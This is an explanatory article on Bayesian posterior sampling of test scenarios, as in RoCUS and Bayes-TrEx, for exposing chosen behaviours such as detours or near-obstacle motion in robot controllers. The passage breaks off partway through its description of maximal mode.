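# Posterior sampling of test scenarios that expose a chosen behaviour in a robot controller

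## What is being tested, and the probability ideas the method uses

Posterior sampling of test scenarios is a way to test the software that steers a robot. The tester names a behaviour, such as taking a long way round or passing close to an obstacle. A sampling program then generates situations that the robot could plausibly meet in use and that lead it to behave that way. The approach uses methods from Bayesian statistics, and testers apply it mainly in simulation, before a robot goes into service.

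*RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) tests several steering programs on a point-sized robot that has to cross a square arena from the lower left to the upper right, with irregular obstacles scattered in between. One program is a hand-written formula that points the robot straight at the goal and, near an obstacle, shrinks the part of the velocity that heads into the obstacle and enlarges the part that runs along its surface. The formula is designed so that the robot always reaches the goal, as long as the goal lies in free space. A tester who only counted arrivals would therefore give it a near-perfect score, but would miss that the robot takes large detours when obstacles cluster in the centre of the arena and travels close beside them when they crowd around the start and the goal.

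Someone about to deploy the robot would want to know in which plausible layouts it shows each trait and what those layouts have in common, even though neither trait is a failure and a detour may well be the right response to a blocked arena. Counting arrivals does not provide this information.

Most robot evaluations count arrivals or a similar measure of success. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) calls success rate the dominant metric in robot learning. In a task-completion test, evaluators write a fixed list of tasks, define what counts as finishing each one, run the robot several times on each task and report the share of runs that succeeded, sometimes with the time taken. A current example is the NVIDIA benchmark described in *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), which has 120 hand-curated pick-and-place tasks. The number of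 runs varies a lot between groups. One team cited in the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) runs each task 50 times on hardware and 200 times in simulation. With few runs, even the success rate is quite uncertain. According to a calculation in another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), 20 successes in 20 trials only support a true rate above about 83%.

More runs would not reveal detours and near misses, because the score does not measure them. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six navigation systems and found contact with the surroundings in 38.5–56.8% of their successful runs. In *RoboEval* (2025), two systems had overlapping success rates but moved the robot along paths averaging 1.7 and 4.6 metres.

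### Controllers, tasks and rollouts

The program under test is the controller, which much of the literature calls a policy. At each time step, it receives the robot's sensor readings and outputs an action, such as a heading or a small movement of each joint. Engineers write some controllers by hand and train others from data.

A task, written *t*, is one concrete situation. In the arena, it is one arrangement of obstacles, which Zhou and colleagues generate from 15 randomly placed points. In their second problem, where a robot arm reaches under a divided table, it is the position of the target. Yang and colleagues use the word similarly, for a scene together with a written instruction. One run of the controller on one task is a rollout, and the sequence of states the robot passes through is the trajectory, written *τ*.

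If neither the controller nor the world contains randomness, the same task always gives the same trajectory. Some controllers do contain randomness, such as a rapidly-exploring random tree. This planner grows branching paths towards random points until one branch reaches the goal, so it can return a different path each time it runs. A task then has a probability distribution over trajectories, written p(*τ*|*t*) and read as "the probability of *τ* given *t*".

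Rollouts mostly take place in a simulator, a program that computes how the world responds to each action. The arena simulator is very simple. It moves the robot by at most 0.03 units in each direction per step, in an arena 2.4 units wide, and if the move would hit an obstacle, it slides the robot along the surface. Details like sliding can affect results substantially. When Pham and colleagues ran their six navigation systems with sliding switched off, so that a robot that hit a wall stayed there, success rates dropped by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. Strictly, results from rollouts apply only to the controller in the simulator used.

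### Why testers run the controller instead of analysing it

Another of the arena controllers is a neural network that learned to imitate example paths. It takes in 18 numbers (the robot's position and 16 distance readings) and passes them through two layers of 200 units to choose among 100 headings. It has roughly 64,000 trained numbers, and no single one represents the distance to keep from a wall. Although the network is tiny by current standards, the practical way to find out what it does in a given layout is to put the robot there and watch.

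Formal verification tries to prove that a controller is safe, rather than only observing its behaviour. The usual tool for controllers is reachability analysis, which starts from a region of possible states, computes step by step a region certain to contain every state the robot could be in next, and checks that none of these regions touches an unsafe state. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, point out that the exact version of this computation is intractable. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Practical tools therefore compute regions that are somewhat too large, so a controller that fails the check may still be safe.

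The excess tends to grow with the size of the network. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, put the limit of such tools at a few hundred neurons, while learned motion planners often have millions of parameters. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), many tools also handle only fairly shallow feedforward networks, while the best robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, for which verification has barely begun.

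Some small networks are exceptions. Kresse and colleagues repaired unsafe controllers until they passed verification on three control benchmarks. Their controllers were a type of network that compiles into a logic circuit. Nath and colleagues left the large planner unverified and certified a network of at most 100 neurons that follows the planner's routes.

A proof would also show only whether the robot can ever enter a stated set of bad states. A tester who wants to know when the robot takes longer than it needs to, or how closely it tends to pass corners, needs a range of examples. The hand-written arena formula, for example, already comes with a mathematical guarantee, but that guarantee covers arrival and collisions and not the length of the path.

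The common fallback is to treat the controller as a black box and search for failures in simulation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists the usual goals of that search: find a disturbance that makes the system fail, find the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. Posterior sampling of behaviours also treats the controller as a black box, but it can target anything the tester can measure on a trajectory, whether or not it counts as a failure.

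### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The method uses Bayes' rule from probability theory. Suppose a shop sends 70% of its parcels with courier A and 30% with courier B. Courier A delivers 10% of its parcels late, and courier B delivers 40% late. If a parcel is late, Bayes' rule gives the probability that each courier had it.

The prior is the probability that B had the parcel before anyone knew about the delay, which was 30%. The likelihood is the probability of a delay if B had the parcel, which was 40%. Out of every 100 parcels, 7 are late ones from A and 12 are late ones from B, so the posterior probability that B had the late parcel is 12 out of 19, or 63%. To apply Bayes' rule, you multiply the prior by the likelihood for each possibility, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

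In a robot test the possibilities are tasks. The prior, π(*t*), is the probability of meeting each task in deployment. The number that multiplies it is a score for how strongly the resulting run shows the chosen behaviour. Here is the arithmetic for detours in the arena, with invented figures and only three kinds of layout:

| Layout | Prior | Detour score | Prior × score | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
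| Direct route nearly clear | 70% | 0.02 | 0.014 | 10% |
| Obstacles partly across it | 25% | 0.30 | 0.075 | 54% |
| Obstacles right across it | 5% | 1.00 | 0.050 | 36% |

A program that draws layouts in the posterior proportions will show the tester mostly moderate detours, which the robot makes fairly often, and a good number of large ones. Uneventful runs will make up a tenth of the sample, compared with 70% of an ordinary random sample. The three kinds of layout are a simplification. With 15 obstacle points, a real layout is a list of 30 coordinates, and there are too many possible lists to put in a table, so the method has to sample.

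Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they use the Bayesian terms "quite liberally", and "likelihood" is the easiest to misunderstand. In the parcel example, the 63% is a degree of belief about an unknown fact. In the robot test, the layout and the detour are both known, because the program generated the layout and the rollout measured the detour. The score reflects what the tester is interested in. Squaring every score in the table, to favour the most dramatic detours, would raise the last row from 36% to 69% without any new evidence about the robot. The estimate of how often the robot will meet a blocked route in service is still 5%, not 36%.

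Bayes' rule also has a more conventional use in robot testing. Yang and colleagues run a policy under varied conditions, such as different camera positions and object distances, record which runs succeed, and estimate which conditions are associated with success or failure. Their likelihood is the usual one, the probability of an outcome under given conditions.

### RoCUS, and representative versus extreme scenarios

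Yilun Zhou, Serena Booth, Nadia Figueroa and Julie Shah developed RoCUS (Robot Controller Understanding via Sampling) at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and presented it at the Conference on Robot Learning in London in November 2021. It is modelled on Bayes-TrEx, a tool that three of the four had built with Ankit Shah for examining image classifiers. Gordon (2021), in *More transparency and understanding into machine behaviors*, gives the example of a doctor who uses Bayes-TrEx to find X-ray images that a diagnosis system misread with high confidence. RoCUS applies the idea to robots, where the sampler has to generate a whole situation and the behaviour appears only over the course of a run. Zhou and colleagues knew of no earlier work that did this for robots.

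Zhou and colleagues test a controller more to understand it than to grade it. They want engineers and users to have an accurate mental picture of it before deployment, including behaviour that nobody wrote into its objective. They cite the first killing of a pedestrian by an autonomous vehicle, in 2018, shortly before which the company responsible had reportedly been working on the smoothness of the ride. They take the episode as a sign of how hard it is to balance every priority in a single objective, and therefore of how important it is to test the resulting controller.

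Unlike most testing researchers, Zhou and colleagues look for what they call representative scenarios, which show the chosen behaviour and are also likely to occur. A tester looking for extreme cases might find that a self-driving car swerves very badly when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles an hour, but this is not much use if the car will only ever drive in New York City. It would be more useful to learn that the car swerves, less violently, when a pedestrian steps towards it at low speed. Zhou and colleagues consider finding representative scenarios at least as important as finding extreme ones, and say that testers often overlook it.

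This seems right for someone who wants to know how a robot ordinarily behaves, but it is less reassuring where a very rare event could kill someone. In the table above, no score can exceed 1, so a layout with a prior of one in a million would almost never appear in the sample, however badly the robot behaved in it. Testers who worry mainly about such events need a search that favours failures more strongly.

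Which scenarios are representative also depends on where the car is deployed. The same car with the same software would need a different prior in farming country, where farm animals belong in the sample.

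## Describing the tasks and measuring the behaviour

Before sampling, the tester has to supply a probability distribution over tasks and a formula that turns a trajectory into one number. The sampler has no other information about which situations are realistic or which behaviour is worrying, so an error in either input directly affects the results.

### Two task priors

For the arena, Zhou and colleagues draw each coordinate of the 15 obstacle points uniformly between −0.7 and 0.7. The arena itself runs from −1.2 to 1.2 on both axes, and the robot travels from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). To turn the points into solid shapes, they centre a smooth bump, called a radial basis function, on each one and add the bumps together:

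*e*(**p**) = Σᵢ exp(−*γ* ‖**p** − **p**ᵢ‖²)

Here **p** is any location in the arena, **p**ᵢ is the *i*-th obstacle point, and ‖**p** − **p**ᵢ‖ is the distance between them. A location belongs to an obstacle if *e*(**p**) exceeds a threshold *η*. The settings are *γ* = 25 and *η* = 0.9. Each bump has height 1 at its centre, so a threshold below 1 ensures that every obstacle point lies inside an obstacle. A point on its own becomes a disc with a radius of about 0.065. Because the bumps add up, two points within about 0.36 of each other merge into a single obstacle, even if their separate discs would be too far apart to touch. This merging produces the irregular shapes.

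Every layout of 15 points inside the square has the same prior density, and every other layout has a density of zero. An obstacle blocks the straight route whenever a point lands within 0.065 of the diagonal. All 15 points miss that strip only about 13% of the time, so the robot usually has to take a detour. It always has a way round, because even 15 points piled up at the edge of their square would produce an obstacle that stops about 0.16 short of the arena wall. The number of points, the start and the goal never vary, so the samples cannot show how a controller would cope with a different goal or twice as many obstacle points.

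For the arm, Zhou and colleagues draw the three coordinates of the target uniformly from two boxes, one on each side of the upright part of the table's T-shaped divider. From left to right, the boxes cover −0.5 to −0.05 and 0.05 to 0.5. The other two coordinates range from −0.3 to 0.2 and from 0.65 to 1.0 in both boxes. Because the boxes are the same size, half of the targets fall on each side. If most of the targets that bring out a behaviour lie on the left, the imbalance therefore comes from the robot or its controller and not from the prior.

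Both priors are uniform over a permitted region. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, mention estimating the prior from historical data instead. They sample likely failures of systems such as drone swarms, where the uncertain quantity is a wind field with 1,280 parameters. With either kind of prior, the tester needs a formula for the density, at least up to a constant factor, because the sampler compares the probabilities of two tasks. A tester who has only logged situations needs to fit a distribution to them first.

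### When the prior is wrong

RoCUS scenarios are only as representative as the prior. For a robot bound for a warehouse, where obstacles stand in long rows, the arena prior would produce scattered clumps instead. Ordinary benchmarks have the same weakness. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. According to *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), LIBERO's original test conditions closely resemble its training conditions, while deployment conditions can differ substantially. The revised benchmark adds some changes that last a whole run and others that happen partway through. The arena prior cannot represent a change partway through a run, because each task is a fixed layout.

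A tester who later gets a better prior can sometimes correct the old samples instead of running the sampler again. RoCUS draws each task and trajectory with a probability proportional to

score(*τ*, *t*) × p(*τ*|*t*) × π(*t*)

where the score reflects how well the run shows the target behaviour. Under a new prior π′(*t*), only the last factor changes. Dividing the new expression by the old one cancels the score and the controller's term p(*τ*|*t*), which leaves a weight for each sample:

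*w*(*t*) = π′(*t*) / π(*t*)

The tester counts each old sample *w* times instead of once, so the average of any quantity *f*, such as path length, is Σ*w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ. The controller does not have to run again, because what it does in a given layout does not depend on how common the layout is. Statisticians call this importance sampling. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) uses the same kind of ratio to estimate a system's failure rate from simulations deliberately skewed towards failure.

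Here is the calculation for the three invented kinds of layout from the previous section, moved to a site where obstacles block the direct route much more often:

| Layout | Old prior | New prior | Weight | Old posterior | New posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct route nearly clear | 70% | 30% | 0.43 | 10% | 1% |
| Obstacles partly across it | 25% | 30% | 1.2 | 54% | 18% |
| Obstacles right across it | 5% | 40% | 8 | 36% | 81% |

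Uneven weights reduce precision. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, (Σ*w*ᵢ)² / Σ*w*ᵢ². In this example, 1,000 old samples give about the same precision as 530 equally weighted ones.

Reweighting works only if the old prior allowed every task that the new one allows. If the new site can have an obstacle point at (0.9, 0) and the old prior excluded it, the old sample contains no such layout to reweight. *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) places the same condition on a similar ratio, which compares how often a situation arises in deployment with how often it arises for the expert that the policy imitates. It also shows that moving a fixed policy to its deployment conditions can raise or lower its average imitation error, depending on whether the situations that become more common are those in which it imitates the expert badly.

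Even when the old prior covers the new one, the method can fail on a task with many coordinates. Suppose the new prior confines each of the 30 obstacle coordinates to the middle half of its old range. If the old samples are distributed like the old prior, each has a chance of 0.5³⁰, about one in a billion, of falling within the new prior. A run that keeps 5,000 samples would almost certainly have none left. Trimming each range by only a tenth would leave about 210. The arm's targets have three coordinates, so halving every range within each box would leave about 625.

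The cancellation also holds only if the controller and the simulator stay the same, so a software update or a more slippery floor requires new rollouts. RoCUS also sets the strictness of its score using ordinary runs under the old prior. After reweighting, a detour that was unusual under that prior therefore still counts as a strong example, even if it is routine at the new site.

### Intentional and emergent behaviours

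The tester also has to decide what to measure. Zhou and colleagues distinguish intentional behaviours, which the designer put into the controller's objective, from emergent ones, which nobody specified. In the arm problem, the final distance between the gripper and the target is intentional for all three controllers. The hand-written formula pulls the gripper towards the target, and the tree planner searches for a path that ends there. The third controller, a network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), earned more reward the closer the gripper got to the target.

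If the reward depends only on distance, any smoothness emerges without being rewarded directly. The arm may move smoothly to some targets and jerkily to others because of how its joints are arranged, chance events in training, or the kinds of motion the network learns most easily.

The same behaviour can be intentional in one controller and emergent in another. The arena formula has explicit terms that steer the robot round obstacles, whereas the imitation network learns to avoid them only from its example paths. It is probably better to start a search with emergent behaviours, since nobody tracked them during development. Intentional behaviours are still worth checking, because a controller can fail to meet its objective and the objective itself can be wrong.

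### Turning a trajectory into a number

Most RoCUS behaviour functions add up some quantity along the path. The tester chooses *V*(**x**), a number for each point **x** on the path, and computes one of two line integrals:

*b* = ∫ *V*(**x**) d*s*  or  *b* = (1/*L*) ∫ *V*(**x**) d*s*

Here d*s* is a very short piece of the path and *L* is its total length. In practice, a program multiplies *V* by the length of each small step and adds up the results. Dividing by *L* turns the total into an average, so a trajectory does not get a high value just for being long. For an arm, **x** can be the gripper's position or the list of joint angles.

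| Behaviour | *V*(**x**) | Total or average | What it finds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectory length | 1 | Total | High: wasteful paths |
| Straight-line deviation | ‖**x** − proj(**x**)‖, where proj(**x**) is the nearest point on the line from start to finish | Average | High: wide detours |
| Obstacle clearance | *d*(**x**), the distance to the nearest obstacle | Average | Low: paths close to obstacles |
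| Jerk | ‖d³**x**/d*t*³‖, the rate at which acceleration changes (*t* is time here) | Average | High: abrupt motion |
| Legibility | p(*g* ∣ **x**), the probability of the true goal *g* given the current position | Average | Low: motion that hides the destination |

Near-obstacle velocity takes a slightly different form. It is an average of the speed *v* that gives more weight to places close to an obstacle:

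*b* = ∫ (*v*/*d*) d*s* ÷ ∫ (1/*d*) d*s*

Suppose a robot covers half of its path at speed 1 with 1 unit of clearance, and the other half at speed 0.2 with 0.1 units of clearance. The weights are 1 and 10, so its near-obstacle velocity is (1 + 2)/11, or 0.27. If it moved at speed 0.2 through the open half and at speed 1 near the obstacle, the value would be 0.93, although its average velocity and average clearance would be the same.

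Suppose a robot makes a detour, going from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) by way of the corner (−1, 1). It travels 2 units up and 2 units across, so the length is 4, compared with 2.83 for the straight line. Its distance from the diagonal grows steadily from 0 to 1.41 at the corner and then shrinks steadily back to 0, so the mean deviation is 0.71. If the robot instead climbs the diagonal like a staircase, in ten steps of 0.2 up and 0.2 across, the length is still 4 but the mean deviation falls to 0.07. Only the deviation distinguishes the wide detour from the path that stays close to the diagonal.

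Length and deviation can identify wasteful detours but not dangerous ones. The route through the corner might keep well away from a cluster of obstacles in the middle or run right beside a row of them. To find unsafe detours, the tester needs to measure obstacle clearance or near-obstacle velocity. Jerk can reveal clumsiness that has little to do with the route. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) describes an example with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large trained policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to actions. When the researchers changed the camera angle, the robot dropped a bowl, picked it up again and still completed the task. The drop did not affect the success rate, but it showed up in the average jerk and the total gripper movement.

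### Where the formulas mislead

Averaging a measurement over a whole run can hide a brief but important event. Suppose a robot stays 0.5 units from every obstacle for most of a 4-unit path, but passes within 0.01 units of one for the remaining 0.1 units. Its average clearance is 0.49. A robot that stays 0.4 units away throughout has a lower average, so a search for low average clearance would select this safer run and miss the near-collision.

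The obvious fix is to use the smallest distance along the path, min *d*(**x**). The sampler only requires a number, so it can use this minimum even though it is not a line integral. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (2024) uses the minimum to measure safety around people, and *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) suggests both the minimum and the average as metrics. Looking at both makes sense because the minimum is the same for one brief close pass as for a whole journey along a wall at that distance.

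Near-obstacle velocity doesn't show how close a robot passes to an obstacle if the robot moves at a constant speed. The formula divides by the sum of the weights, so the value equals that speed at any distance. The arena's imitation network always commands steps of the same length, so the measure would reveal very little about it. Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, use *v*/*d* itself within 1.25 metres of an obstacle, so halving the distance at a given speed doubles the value, and they record both the maximum and the mean.

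They also put different obstacles, such as a baby or a trash bin, in the same place in their simulated kitchens and check whether the robot takes more care around the baby. The policies they tested, all built on large pretrained models, did not do so consistently. A clearance formula based on distance alone would treat the two cases alike, but *b*(*τ*, *t*) can depend on the task, so a tester can weight obstacles differently.

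A path may be short because the robot never reached its goal. The arena's imitation network gets stuck in about 10% of runs, and a search for short trajectories could easily return those runs. *StratMamba* (2026), a paper on obstacle avoidance with laser sensors, deals with this by computing path efficiency (straight-line distance divided by actual path length) only for successful runs. Zhou and colleagues excluded the hand-written controller from their search for short arm movements because it failed so often.

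The averages also run over distance rather than time, so standing still does not affect them. A robot that stops for a minute beside someone's chair has the same average clearance as one that passes without stopping.

Legibility is the hardest of these behaviours to pin down. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, call a motion legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer its goal. Their score is

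∫ P(goal | path so far) *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *t* is again time and *f*(*t*) can be *T* − *t* for a run of duration *T*, so that early clues count most. To estimate the probability, they compare how efficient the path so far would be as part of a trip to each possible goal. A legible motion may well be longer than necessary. An arm that reaches for the right-hand one of two objects makes its intention clearer by swinging further to the right.

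The arena has only one goal, so an observer has no goals to choose between. Zhou and colleagues instead measure legibility by the cosine of the angle between the robot's heading and the direction to the goal, which is 1 when the robot heads straight for the goal and −1 when it heads directly away. For any path that reaches the goal, the average of this cosine along the path equals the path efficiency. Over a short step d*s*, the distance to the goal shrinks by the cosine times d*s*, so the integral over the whole path is the original straight-line distance, and dividing by the path length *L* gives the efficiency. The corner route and the staircase both score 2.83/4, or 0.71. A search for the least legible successful runs in the arena is therefore a search for the longest ones, which fits the large detours the search found.

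Even a carefully designed formula can stop matching human judgement at extreme values, which is where a tester is likely to look. Dragan and Srinivasa made seven trajectories, each straying further from the expected path to raise its legibility score. People watched a video of the motion and stopped it once they felt sure of the robot's goal, which gave 297 usable responses. Measured legibility rose at first and then levelled off, although the formula's score kept rising with more exaggeration. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a trajectory, and they were more confident about the goal when the exaggeration was moderate than when it was most extreme.

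### Behaviours that have no formula

Some behaviours, such as putting a cup down carelessly, are easy to recognise but hard to define. A tester could show a recording of the rollout to a vision-language model (VLM), which answers questions about images or video, and use the answer as the behaviour value. *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion* (2026) proposes a similar step for planning, in which a VLM scores pictures of candidate paths by how well they fit a request, such as staying away from the lamp.

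In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested VLMs on a simpler judgement, whether the robot had completed its task. They collected 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated, and gave them to 13 models. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. The models did fairly well when they could judge the outcome by which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole, none scored above 0.60.

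All five models that their developers had trained to detect robot failures scored below the general-purpose models they started from, though two of the gaps were tiny. One of the five models, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which about 80% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced set from the same source, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

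Navasardyan and colleagues inspected the models' reasoning and found that it tended to favour success when the evidence was ambiguous. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the second-best model, Gemma-4-31B-it, described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. Cropping the picture to the part that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 judgements but making 160 correct ones wrong. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. FailBench also doesn't measure how the robot moved, such as whether it was careless before it succeeded.

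RoCUS works best with a graded value, so a tester might use the model's confidence instead of a yes-or-no answer. That only makes sense if the confidence is reliable. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) compared three VLMs on robot safety and found that the reliability of their confidence differed substantially, with Qwen's the most reliable.

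Judging errors do the most damage when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1% of ordinary runs show the behaviour, and the judge is right 77% of the time whether or not it is present. Out of 10,000 runs, the judge would correctly flag 77 and wrongly flag 2,277. Only about 3% of the flagged runs would show the behaviour, so a sampler that relied on this judge would mostly collect false positives.

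## Defining the posterior over tasks and trajectories

To choose which runs the tester should see, the sampler needs a score as well as a task prior and a behaviour function. The detour scores in the first section were invented, but RoCUS computes a score from each run's behaviour value. How it does so largely determines whether the samples are typical, extreme or barely different from ordinary runs.

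### The exact posterior

Suppose a tester wants to know which road conditions lead to a commute of exactly an hour, an example from Zhou and colleagues. Write *b*\* for the target value, here 60 minutes. The obvious distribution to sample from is that of ordinary runs, restricted to those that hit the target:

p(*t*, *τ* | *b* = *b*\*) ∝ p(*b* = *b*\* | *t*, *τ*) × p(*τ*|*t*) × π(*t*)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The first factor is the score, which here is 1 if the behaviour value equals the target and 0 otherwise. The last two factors describe ordinary runs, as before.

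No program can usefully sample from a posterior that requires an exact match. A simulated commute might take 59.8 minutes or 60.003, but the chance that it takes exactly 60 is zero. A tester who ran ordinary tasks and kept only the exact matches would keep none. A guided random walk, the kind of sampler RoCUS uses, would also fail. It chooses its next step by comparing the density at the current task with the density at a nearby one, and both are zero almost everywhere, so it can't detect that a 58-minute commute is closer to the target than a 20-minute one.

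### The relaxation from Bayes-TrEx

Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021) had already met this problem with image classifiers in *BAYES-TREX*. They wanted realistic images for which a classifier would return chosen class probabilities, such as 50% corgi and 50% bread. Almost no images meet such a condition exactly, so they relaxed it. They added hypothetical Gaussian noise, with standard deviation *σ*, to the classifier's output and looked for images whose noisy output equals the target. An image whose original output is slightly off target then gets a slightly lower score instead of zero, which helps guide the sampler towards the target. As *σ* shrinks to zero, the relaxed distribution approaches the exact one.

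The samples included kinds of image that were scarce in ordinary test sets. One classifier worked on CLEVR, a collection of rendered scenes of simple solids. Booth and colleagues found a scene containing only cylinders and cubes, yet the classifier was 97.1% confident that it contained one sphere. When they removed a small red cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they looked for images that the classifier rated equally likely to be either of two digits, and found some for 38 of the 45 possible pairs. The 10,000 MNIST test images contained only 12 ambiguous examples, covering 10 pairs.

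They also compared two classifiers trained on house numbers, one of which had been adapted to handwritten digits. The adapted classifier was more accurate on handwritten digits overall, at 71% against 61%. But when Booth and colleagues sampled images that each classifier labelled with high confidence, and checked 100 of them by hand, the adapted one was right only 72% of the time, against 80% for the other. It seems to have become overconfident, which the overall accuracy did not show.

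RoCUS adds the same kind of noise to the behaviour value. If *b̂* is the noisy value, drawn from a normal distribution centred on *b*, the relaxed posterior is

p(*t*, *τ* | *b̂* = *b*\*) ∝ exp(−(*b* − *b*\*)² / 2*σ*²) × p(*τ*|*t*) × π(*t*)

The exponential is the score, which equals 1 for a run exactly on target, 0.61 for a run one *σ* away and 0.01 for a run three *σ* away. Every task that the prior allows now has nonzero density.

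The simulator measures the behaviour exactly, so the noise is fictional. Approximate Bayesian computation fits a simulator to data by keeping the settings whose output is close to the observations. *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results* (Wilkinson, 2008) shows that this method gives the exact answer for a slightly different model, in which the observations contain an error with a particular distribution. By the same reasoning, the relaxed posterior is the exact distribution over runs given a reading of *b*\* from an instrument with error *σ*. By choosing *σ*, the tester therefore decides how close to *b*\* a run's behaviour needs to be.

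### Matching mode, and setting *σ* from *α*

The version with a stated target is called matching mode. Booth and colleagues could use *σ* = 0.05 in all their experiments because probabilities always run from 0 to 1, but robot behaviours have no common scale. In the arena, average jerk is around 0.001 and average clearance is around 0.3, so a single *σ* could not suit both.

In RoCUS, the tester instead sets *α*, the posterior volume, and the program computes *σ* from it. The program runs the controller on tasks sampled from the prior and records the behaviour values. It then sets *σ* so that a fraction *α* of these values falls between *b*\* − √3*σ* and *b*\* + √3*σ*.

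The √3 comes from replacing the bell curve with a flat one. A uniform distribution that extends a distance *a* either side of its centre has variance *a*²/3, so its standard deviation equals *σ* when *a* = √3*σ*. If the score were flat, sampling would mean running ordinary tasks and keeping only those inside the window, and the tester would keep exactly a share *α*. With the bell curve this is only approximately true, because a run at the edge of the window still scores 0.22 and runs outside it count a little. Wilkinson makes the same swap in the other direction, replacing a uniform error of ±*δ* with a normal one with variance *δ*²/3. In one of Wilkinson's examples, the two posteriors differ visibly at *δ* = 1 and are indistinguishable at *δ* = 0.1.

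Suppose ordinary commutes follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 minutes and a standard deviation of 10. With a target of 60 minutes and *α* = 5%, the window runs from about 55.7 to 64.3 minutes, which makes *σ* about 2.5 minutes. The sampled commutes then average 58.9 minutes, slightly below the target, because commutes just under an hour are more common than commutes just over it.

With an *α* this large, the tester would not strictly need a random walk. Wilkinson's version of rejection sampling accepts each ordinary run with a probability equal to its score. Here it would need about 28 runs for each one it accepts, which is practical in a fast simulator. The number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/*α*, so a tester who wants rarer behaviour has more reason to use a guided search. A small *α* also makes *σ* harder to estimate. If *α* is 1% and the tester has 2,000 ordinary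 runs, the width of the window depends on only the 20 runs closest to the target.

The result does not depend on the unit of measurement. If the tester records the commutes in seconds instead of minutes, the values, the target, the window and *σ* all become 60 times larger. The score depends only on (*b* − *b*\*)/*σ*, which stays the same.

### Targets that no run can reach

RoCUS returns samples even if the target is impossible, because it widens the window until it covers a share *α* of runs. Suppose the tester of the commutes asks for 120 minutes, eight standard deviations above the mean. To cover 5% of ordinary runs, the window has to extend down to about 56 minutes, so *σ* becomes 37 minutes. The score then hardly differs between one ordinary commute and another, and the sampled commutes average 45.5 minutes, which is less extreme than the sample the tester got with the earlier, lower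 target.

A similar but much milder effect appears in the RoCUS experiments. Zhou and colleagues sampled arena layouts with a target of zero for straight-line deviation. The mean deviation fell from 0.256 in ordinary runs to 0.084 in the samples for the hand-written formula, and from 0.470 to 0.162 for the tree planner. For the imitation network it fell only from 0.378 to 0.301, so the network's sampled runs were somewhat straighter than usual but still well away from a straight line.

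*Model Misspecification in ABC* (Frazier, Robert and Rousseau, 2017) shows how accepting a fixed fraction of simulations can hide a poor match to the data. It tests approximate Bayesian computation with a simulator that cannot match both the mean and the spread of the data at any setting. Accepting the closest 1% of 25,000 simulated datasets always yields 250, however poor the match, and the resulting estimates looked fairly stable. If the tolerance instead shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows, the method eventually accepts almost nothing, which makes the problem visible. One of the checks the paper proposes is to watch how the acceptance rate changes as the tolerance gets smaller.

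With RoCUS, the easiest check is whether *σ* is narrow enough for the behaviour of interest, and the tester can make it before sampling. A *σ* of 37 minutes, for example, is too wide for someone interested in two-hour commutes. After sampling, the tester should compare the sampled behaviour values with both the target and the ordinary runs. Booth and colleagues report these figures for their classifiers. Images sampled for full confidence in "two blue spheres" had a mean confidence of 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so a fair number must have missed the target.

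The sampler may also miss behaviour that the controller does show. Booth and colleagues considered this possibility when they switched to a generator of sharper, more realistic digits and could rarely find ambiguous ones. Either the sampler could not search this generator's images, or the classifier was almost never uncertain about a sharp digit. To find out which, they trained another classifier to be uncertain between each digit and the next, and ran the same sampler on it. The sampler found ambiguous images for all ten pairs, so they concluded that the original classifier was rarely uncertain. A robot tester could run the same check with a controller built to show the behaviour.

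### Maximal mode and the swerving car

Often the tester has no particular number in mind and wants the behaviour to be as strong as possible. An infinite target would not work in the formula above, since every run is infinitely far from it. Maximal mode first squeezes the behaviour onto a scale that has an upper end:

*b*₀ = (*b* − mean) / standard deviation

*β* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*₀))

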